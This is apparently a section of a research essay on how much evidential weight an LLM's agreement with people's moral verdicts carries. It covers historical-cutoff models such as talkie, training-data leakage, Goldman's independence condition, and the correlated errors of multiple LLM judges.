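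Yakura and colleagues report that participants who talked with talkie often pointed out inconsistencies between its general support for equality and its judgments about particular groups. Researchers could turn this into a systematic test by taking a principle that talkie has already stated, applying it to a case and asking for the verdict again. If the verdict moved towards the modern one, that might be because the principles of 1930 already supported that verdict, or because talkie's verdicts move towards whatever conclusion is argued for. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to argue just as hard for the opposite conclusion with other copies of talkie, using principles from the same period, and see whether their verdicts changed as easily.

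### How the twin could help

Yakura and colleagues suggest comparing talkie with its modern twin, which would remove most of the differences that complicate the comparison with GPT-5.5. The twin is a base model, so it should be compared with talkie's base model, and researchers could test both by having them complete unfinished sentences. If the sentences were about practices that most people accepted in 1930 and most condemn now, each practice would have one of four outcomes.

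| talkie | Modern twin | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts | Condemns | The verdict depends on text from after 1930 |
| Condemns | Condemns | Text from before 1931 was enough, or later text leaked in |
| Accepts | Accepts | Neither model picked up today's verdict, perhaps through lack of ability |
| Condemns | Accepts | Chance, or a difference between printed books and web pages |

The second outcome is the interesting one, but a model that tends to condemn things would also produce it. The researchers should therefore include practices that people accepted in both periods, such as teaching a child to swim, and others that people condemned in both, such as robbing a traveller. They could also use the condemned practices to measure how much the two models agree when opinion has not changed, which they cannot do with the 12 contested questions.

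The twin is still not a perfect match for talkie, because it was trained on web pages rather than printed works, and people write differently in a forum post than in a legal judgment. A closer twin would be trained on recent books and newspapers with scanning errors added.

A series of models with different cutoffs would be even better, because it could show roughly when a value judgment appears. Liu has done this on a small scale for knowledge of history, training three models of the same design on Chinese text with different end dates. Luo and colleagues mention Ranke-4B, a family of models with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. If models in such a family began to condemn a practice at a cutoff of 1938, researchers could search the text added since the previous cutoff for the cause, and check whether the models' judgment changed before or after public opinion did.

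### Text from after the cutoff

The recorded dates of old documents can be wrong, which lets later texts into the training data. Library catalogues often date a journal by the year it began, so later volumes can pass a filter. An early version of TypewriterLM, whose training texts were meant to end in 1913, produced an explanation of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced the answer to a probable source in the journal of the House of Representatives, which began in 1789. Liu first dated each Chinese book by the first dynasty named in its opening lines, which put the collected works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, in the Liang dynasty of the sixth century. Kocur found 11 volumes of Proust in a Polish translation from the late 1930s.

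Levine and colleagues filtered talkie's training text for anachronisms but acknowledge that some got through. The output of an earlier version with 7 billion parameters clearly drew on information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, which began in 1933, and his New Deal laws. The released version can give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

To measure such leakage, Luo and colleagues asked several historical models about 1,744 events and had one of Google's Gemini models grade the answers. The post-trained talkie gave at least some correct information that wasn't in the question for 53% of events before its cutoff and 0.9% of the 1,025 events after it. TypewriterLM did so for about 20% of events before its cutoff and at most 0.6% of those after. The low rates for later events are reassuring, but they are low partly because these models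 recall little about anything.

Luo and colleagues warn that later values are harder to detect than later facts, because a moral opinion isn't tied to a particular year. A single answer can also contain both. TypewriterLM's answer about the Civil Rights Act included the claim that the law "expanded freedom of choice", which gives information about the law and also judges it favourably. Tests on the finished model can't rule out leakage of later text. Liu searched the cleaned Chinese text and found at least four whole books apparently written after 1840, but none of the tests on the model revealed them.

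Even a small proportion of later text can amount to many tokens. Kocur estimates that later text from one of the Polish corpus's two sources makes up between 0.04% and 0.38% of the whole. In a collection the size of talkie's, the same proportions would be between 100 million and 1 billion tokens. For comparison, the small OLMo model that Reblitz-Richardson studied could already distinguish "betrayed" from "greeted" after training on about 2 billion tokens.

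### Modern graders and poor scans

Post-training can introduce modern values even if the old text contains nothing modern. Levine and colleagues first trained talkie on question-and-answer pairs drawn from etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopedias and similar old works. They then had a modern model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade how well talkie's answers followed instructions, and trained talkie to score higher. Finally, they fine-tuned it on selected conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. They acknowledge that this makes talkie's behaviour less true to its period. After this training, the smaller version wrote in numbered lists like a modern website.

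Luo and colleagues were stricter with TypewriterLM, whose training answers could use only common function words and words from an old source passage. It is unclear how much Claude influenced the 12 moral verdicts, because Yakura and colleagues say in one place that talkie had no instruction tuning and in another that it did.

Low ability creates a different problem. All of talkie's text came from paper, and software that reads scanned pages makes many mistakes. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on such scans learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same works. Simple cleaning of the scanned text raised this to about 70%. In tests by Luo and colleagues, talkie's base model answered 56% of easier school science questions correctly, compared with 77% for a modern model less than a third of its size.

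Some answers that look like moral verdicts may therefore be misreadings of the sentence. When Yakura and colleagues tried "For a woman to end a pregnancy is", talkie treated it as a sentence about childbirth, and they had to add the word "deliberately". It also completed sentences about how much a government spends on the poor with "large", which describes the amount rather than judging it.

Leakage, modern graders and misunderstanding can each make a historical model give a modern verdict that its old text does not support. An old-fashioned verdict from talkie is therefore fairly believable as a product of its text, while a surprisingly modern one needs checking. The best check would be to search the training text for later documents on the subject. Luo and colleagues have released TypewriterLM's text, but talkie's creators did not publish theirs with the model. Simon Willison, a software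 developer, quotes Levine as promising to do their best to share the data or at least scripts for reproducing it.

### Whose opinions the old text contains

A model's disagreement with the majority of its period is informative only if researchers know what the majority thought, and printed text is a poor guide to that. *The Archive is Not a Toy* (Polay, Farr and Jack, 2026) criticises talkie on this ground. According to the summary of its argument in Digital Humanities Now's *Editors' Choice* (2026), white, male and elite voices dominate the training text, which came from collections that were easy to obtain digitally. Múlt-kor's *Kirekesztő, rasszista és szexista lett a levéltári anyagokon betanított mesterséges intelligencia* (2026), a Hungarian account of the same critique, adds that handwritten documents and the oral traditions of marginalised groups are missing, and that archives mostly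 hold what powerful people thought worth keeping.

Suppose most writers in talkie's training text disapproved of married women working, but most women in mill towns, who published almost nothing, saw nothing wrong with it. If talkie's answers expressed approval, the model would seem to have reasoned its way beyond the views of its time, even though many people of that time already held the same view. Researchers can check what people who didn't publish thought only on subjects that early pollsters asked about.

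The period is also vague. Talkie's texts end in 1930 but include earlier writing, according to a second summary in Digital Humanities Now. An opinion that was common in 1850 and rare by 1930 could still dominate the collection. The researchers would have to estimate how opinion in the texts divides on each question, decade by decade, before calling any verdict a dissent.

### A common ancestor

Even if a historical model's training texts were all correctly dated and no modern graders were involved, it would still share a source with the people it agrees with, because today's moral views descend from texts written in 1930 or earlier. A woman who condemns battery cages today grew up with laws, novels and religious teaching that developed from those in talkie's training data. If talkie also condemns the cages, both could have inherited the same error, just as two manuscripts copied from one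 original can repeat its mistakes.

Such agreement would still make it less likely that the modern view is an accident of recent campaigns. Between 1930 and 2026, millions of people argued about how to treat animals, and many concluded that cages are cruel. A model trained on none of that argument would have reached the same conclusion from the older principles. This would be useful evidence about what people would accept on reflection, since it suggests that the conclusion was already implicit in what people believed. For a realist, it would leave open whether the older principles were true.

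Using models trained on separate literary traditions could reduce the shared ancestry of the judgments being compared. The writers in Liu's Chinese collection worked before 1840 and had far less contact with European moral thought than any writer in talkie's. If talkie, Lüshi-1840 and a person today all reached the same verdict, shared ancestry would be harder to use as an explanation than if only talkie and the person agreed, though human nature could still account for the agreement. Lüshi-1840 is probably too small to give dependable moral verdicts, and researchers would have to question it in Classical Chinese, which has no word for a battery cage.

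## How much is agreement worth when independence is partial?

Full independence requires that nothing but the truth influences both judges. Dietrich and Spiekermann consider this condition of limited significance in the real world, and it certainly doesn't hold between a person and an LLM trained on human writing. But the woman who condemned battery cages only needs a second opinion that would have been less likely to agree with her if she had been wrong, which doesn't require full independence.

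### Goldman's condition

The philosopher Alvin Goldman worked out this condition in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), a paper on whether a novice should side with the larger number of experts. If a guru's followers believe whatever the guru believes, they are right exactly as often as the guru, but even a thousand of them add nothing to the guru's word.

Goldman's proof uses likelihood ratios. Applied to the woman and the model, it multiplies the ratio for her verdict alone by

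P(model agrees | she is right) / P(model agrees | she is wrong)

A model's agreement with a person adds evidence only if the model is more likely to agree with her when she is right than when she is wrong. Goldman calls this partial conditional independence. If the model always copies her, it agrees with her in both cases, so its agreement adds nothing. Its agreement also adds nothing if it agrees with her 40% of the time whether she is right or wrong. Goldman calls such a source a "non-discriminating reflector".

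An opinion can meet this condition in two ways. It can be formed without relying on the other person's opinion, as when two scientists run separate experiments. It can also come from evaluating that opinion critically, as when someone hears an expert's reasons, thinks of objections the expert never considered, and finds that the objections fail. An LLM is unlikely to form opinions the first way, because it is pretrained on human writing. The second is more plausible, because a model trained on the campaigners' case against cages has usually also been trained on the egg producers' replies. The model's agreement with the campaigners adds evidence if better replies from the producers would have changed its verdict.

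The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a novice who sees no sign that experts depend on each other could assume they are independent and count them. Goldman disagreed, because people who work in the same field very often share some earlier influence. The case against assuming independence is even stronger for LLMs, because their developers train them on much of the same text.

### Can a dependent opinion still count?

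Jennifer Lackey argued in 2013 that even a dependent opinion usually counts for something. Barnett's *Belief Dependence* illustrates her argument with a student who copies a classmate's answer in a logic exam. The matching answer is worth something if the student checks it first, or at least checks that the classmate is good at logic. A blindly copied answer is worth nothing, but Lackey attributes this to the student's irrationality, so her explanation needs no special principle about dependence.

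Barnett replies with a case in which nobody is irrational. Millions of people use the same method to tell a chick's sex from the way it struts. The method is right 90% of the time, and nobody misapplies it. When they all say that a chick is male, an onlooker should be 90% confident, just as if only one of them had said so, even if they have never met. Much the same is true of asking a million copies of the same LLM about battery cages.

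According to Barnett, the extra opinions are worthless because anyone who knew the first could have predicted the rest with certainty. This also explains why checking matters. Suppose a model starts from the woman's verdict, never abandons a correct one, and catches half of her mistakes. It always agrees if she is right and agrees half the time if she is wrong, so its agreement doubles the odds that she is right. Combined with her own ratio of 4, this gives a ratio of 8, which raises a starting probability of 50% to 89%.

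Occasional disagreement is not enough to show independence. In another of Barnett's cases, a student rolls a die and copies a classmate's answer to a logic question, unless the die shows six, in which case the student writes the opposite. The student is right more often than not and sometimes disagrees with the classmate, but the student's answer adds no evidence because the die has no connection with logic. A model that reproduced common human opinion with random errors would also add no evidence.

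Barnett also shows that dependence can sometimes make agreement more valuable. Two people with complementary skills may rarely be wrong about the same question. If they were never both wrong, their agreement would be conclusive. A person and a model with very different weaknesses might have some of this advantage.

### The arithmetic of partial copying

Between a perfect copy and an independent judge, the value of agreement depends on how often the model copies. Suppose the model copies the woman's verdict with probability c and otherwise judges independently, and that each of them is right 80% of the time. The likelihood ratio for their shared verdict is

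0.8(c + 0.8(1 − c)) / 0.2(c + 0.2(1 − c))

The top line is the probability that both condemn the cages if cages are wrong, and the bottom line is the probability that both do so if cages are acceptable.

| Probability of copying (c) | Likelihood ratio | Belief, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 94% |
| 0.1 | 11.7 | 92% |
| 0.5 | 6 | 86% |
| 0.9 | 4.3 | 81% |
| 1 | 4 | 80% |

Copying half the time removes well over half the benefit. If the woman is wrong, an independent model would agree with her only 20% of the time, but one that copies half the time would agree 60% of the time.

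Disagreement keeps its full value as evidence because, in this setup, a model that disagrees with her cannot have copied her. Her belief should therefore fall from 80% to 50%, however often the model copies her in other cases. At c = 0.5, agreement would raise her belief by only six percentage points, while disagreement would lower it by 30. This assumes that the model's disagreements come from judgment rather than chance.

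Hardly any model has copied this particular woman. More often, she and the model follow the same body of writing. Suppose she follows it with probability a, the model follows it with probability b, and the writing is also right 80% of the time. The formula still holds, with c = a × b. If each follows the writing half the time, c is only 0.25 and the belief is 89%. Their agreement is stronger evidence when either one follows the common source less often.

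No current method measures c for moral judgments. With an answer key, researchers could calculate it from shared mistakes. If a model repeated 60% of a person's mistakes, then c + 0.2(1 − c) = 0.6, so c = 0.5. Without an answer key, they have only the rate of agreement, which different values of c can produce. A model with c = 0.5 would agree with the woman 84% of the time, but two fully independent judges who were each right 91% of the time would also agree with each other 84% of the time.

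Sunkavalli (2026), in *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor–Judge Error Correlation*, tries to estimate something similar without an answer key. The method takes scores from at least two LLM judges and two reference sets, such as human ratings, and estimates how strongly the errors in each reference set correlate with the errors the judges share. It assumes that only one factor besides true quality makes the scores correlate. In Sunkavalli's preliminary test, this assumption fit neither of two real panels, one of human raters and one of LLMs from six providers.

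Even where the assumption seems to fit, if a bias affects every judge and reference set equally, the method counts it as true quality. In ethics, the method could not distinguish a prejudice shared by people and models from moral insight.

### Ten models are not ten opinions

The woman might ask ten LLMs instead of one. If every pair has errors with correlation r, then n models count as roughly

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

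independent ones. Ten models with a correlation of 0.6 count as 10/6.4, or about 1.6. However many models she added, the number could not exceed 1/r, which is about 1.7. For two equally accurate judges in the copying example, r is simply c.

The formula comes from the statistics of survey sampling. It assumes that every judge's error has the same variance v and every pair of errors has the same correlation r. The average error of n judges then has variance v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The average error of m independent judges has variance v/m, and setting the two variances equal gives m. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, warn that the formula does not predict how often a majority vote will be right.

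Unanimous verdicts can differ greatly in how much evidence they provide, even when the average correlation between models is the same. Suppose ten models are each right 80% of the time and have a correlation of 0.6. If all ten follow a single source on the same 60% of questions and judge independently on the rest, unanimous condemnation has a likelihood ratio of only 4.4, compared with 4 for one model. If each model instead decides separately whether to follow the source, and does so 77% of the time, the correlation between any two is still 0.6, but the likelihood ratio is 18. The ratio is higher because at least one model would probably have dissented if the source were mistaken.

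Researchers have measured shared errors on tasks with accepted answers. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on judging whether one sentence follows from another. Hossain and colleagues tested models on judging which of two responses is better.

| Models | Task | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine leading models | Does one sentence follow from another? | 0.39 | 2.2 |
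| Five small open models, each prompted in two ways | Which response is better? | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | Which response is better? | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| The same three | Which response is better, on a safety dataset? | 0.60 | 1.4 |

When all nine of Kohli's models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if they had been independent. "Wrong" means they disagreed with the majority of 100 people, so in a few of these cases the people may have been the ones who were wrong. Kohli estimates that ten human judges would count as four to six independent ones, roughly twice as many as the models.

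More accurate models tend to share more of their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found this even among models from different companies. On one set of four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although for 98.4% of the questions at least one model had the right answer.

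Choosing models from different developers makes their errors only somewhat more independent. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, used readouts of internal activity to see which factual claims 15 models treated as true. Pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of readout, that share rose slightly. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) suggests that models resemble one another because their web data overlap and their training and alignment methods are similar.

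It is harder to say how far this applies to moral questions. An error correlation is defined only if each question has a correct answer, and Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, call the existence of such an answer the main metaphysical assumption behind arguments of this kind. Machidon found that three leading models agreed with one another on 91% of moral items, slightly more than they agreed with the human majority. Shared errors could explain this, but so could the models being more accurate than the people.

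Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial way to detect shared errors when the correct answers are unknown. They present a claim and its opposite separately and count how often two models accept both, which means the models share an error. In text answers to factual questions, this caught between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models accepted. Researchers could do the same with "Battery cages are wrong" and "Battery cages are not wrong". The check would miss cases where both models accept a mistaken claim and reject its opposite, as one would expect them to do if they shared a moral prejudice.

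### The four methods against the routes

Researchers can't measure c directly, so they have to reduce it by closing the routes that produce it. The table divides these routes more finely than before and accounts for how well each method has worked in practice.

| Route of dependence | Old human answers | People with little AI exposure | Training-data attribution | Retraining without some texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
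| AI output influences the person | Closed if the answers predate LLMs | Reduced, but indirect exposure is hard to detect | Open | Open |
| The model learns the respondents' own answers | Closed only if nobody published them | Closed if researchers write the questions after training | Can be found if the developer shares the data | Closed if the filter finds them all |
| The model learns stated verdicts from other writing | Open | Open, though weaker if these people differ from those who wrote most of the text | Estimated, with large errors | Mostly closed |
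| The model learns indirect evidence | Open | Open | Estimated, with larger errors | Open, unless researchers remove far more text |
| Principles and ratings shape the model | Open | Open | Estimated only if the search covers post-training | Closed if researchers use a base model |
| Older culture shapes both | Open | Reduced in distant societies | Open | Reduced by an early cutoff date |
| Human nature and the facts shape both | Open | Open | Open | Open |

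### Combining two methods

Old answers protect the people from the model's influence, and retraining protects the model from the people's. Suppose a university has a box of paper questionnaires from 1994, in which 600 people judged 40 unusual cases of how someone treated an animal, and nobody ever published the results. Researchers could use them as follows:

1. They check that neither the cases nor the answers have appeared in print, and type them up without sending them to any company's model.
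2. They remove judgments about the treatment of animals from a body of training text, then train one model on what is left, one on the full text and one on text that has lost the same amount of unrelated material.
3. They give each base model the 40 cases and record the probability of each verdict, with the options in both orders.
4. They compare the models' verdicts with the majority view in 1994. They also compare two random halves of the respondents, to see how closely people agree with one another.

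Suppose the models trained on the full text and on the control text each match the majority on 34 cases, and the filtered model matches on 30. A model that condemned everything would match on 22, so the full model beats blanket condemnation by 12 cases and the filtered model beats it by 8. AI cannot have influenced the respondents, and the filtered model cannot have learned their answers. If the filter worked, it also did not copy the verdicts from other writing about animals. But it may have inferred them from indirect evidence, such as what people say about cruelty to children.

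Yakura and colleagues' comparison of talkie with old Gallup polls is a rough version of this design, since neither side could have copied the other. But it used only eight questions, which is too few to conclude much.

The formula for a common source illustrates how much the combined design could gain. Suppose the respondents and the full model each follow the same body of writing 80% of the time. Then c = 0.64, and agreement supports 84% confidence. If filtering halves the model's reliance on that writing, c falls to 0.32 and confidence rises to 88%. Also switching to respondents from a distant society who rely on it half as much would lower c to 0.16 and raise confidence to 91%.

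These gains disappear if filtering damages the model. If the filtered model were right only 60% of the time when it didn't follow the common source, its agreement with the 1994 respondents would justify 84% confidence, the same as before the filtering. If an experiment reports only how much text was removed, and not how well the model still reasons about unfamiliar cases, the model's agreement with people could look more valuable than it is.

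### When a common cause is evidence

The combined design leaves some causes of agreement in place, including the facts about animals, the older culture that shaped both the respondents and the remaining text, and human nature. One of these causes is the knowledge that pain is bad, which nearly everyone has from experience and which appears throughout the writing that models are trained on. A researcher could count this knowledge as another source of contamination.

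The case for counting knowledge of suffering as evidence is that, if cages are wrong because hens suffer in them, knowing what suffering is like is part of knowing why they are wrong. Someone who had never suffered or read about suffering would be more independent of a person who had, but would have little basis for a judgment.

The experiences are also separate from one another. Someone who writes that a broken leg hurts did not learn this from an earlier writer. A model trained on millions of such accounts is somewhat like a student in another of Barnett's cases, who asks three friends for their answers and adopts the most popular one. The student's answer adds no evidence for someone who already knows what all three friends said, but for anyone else it can be stronger evidence than a single friend's answer. If the friends are independent and each is right 80% of the time, their majority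 is right about 90% of the time.

On this view, a model that learned from many people could give the woman better evidence than one that judged alone, as long as few of those people got their views from the same source she did.

The argument is stronger for some moral claims than for others. Experience of pain supports the claim that pain is bad for whoever feels it, but it does not show how much a hen's pain matters compared with cheap eggs. People who knew what pain was like have still kept slaves and baited bears. On the question of how much others' pain matters, writers do learn from one another, and their agreement may come from a few influential books. The model also has no pain of its own to report, so its answers can repeat other people's testimony but not add to it.

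Researchers could test which of these influences a verdict depends on by varying the cases. They might describe animals that suffer equally but differ in appeal, such as a rabbit and a rat, and then vary how much one animal suffers. If the verdicts of both people and models change with the suffering but not with the animal's appeal, their agreement probably rests on something relevant to whether the practice is wrong. If both judge the practice more leniently when it harms the rat, they probably share a bias, and the second verdict adds less evidence to the first.
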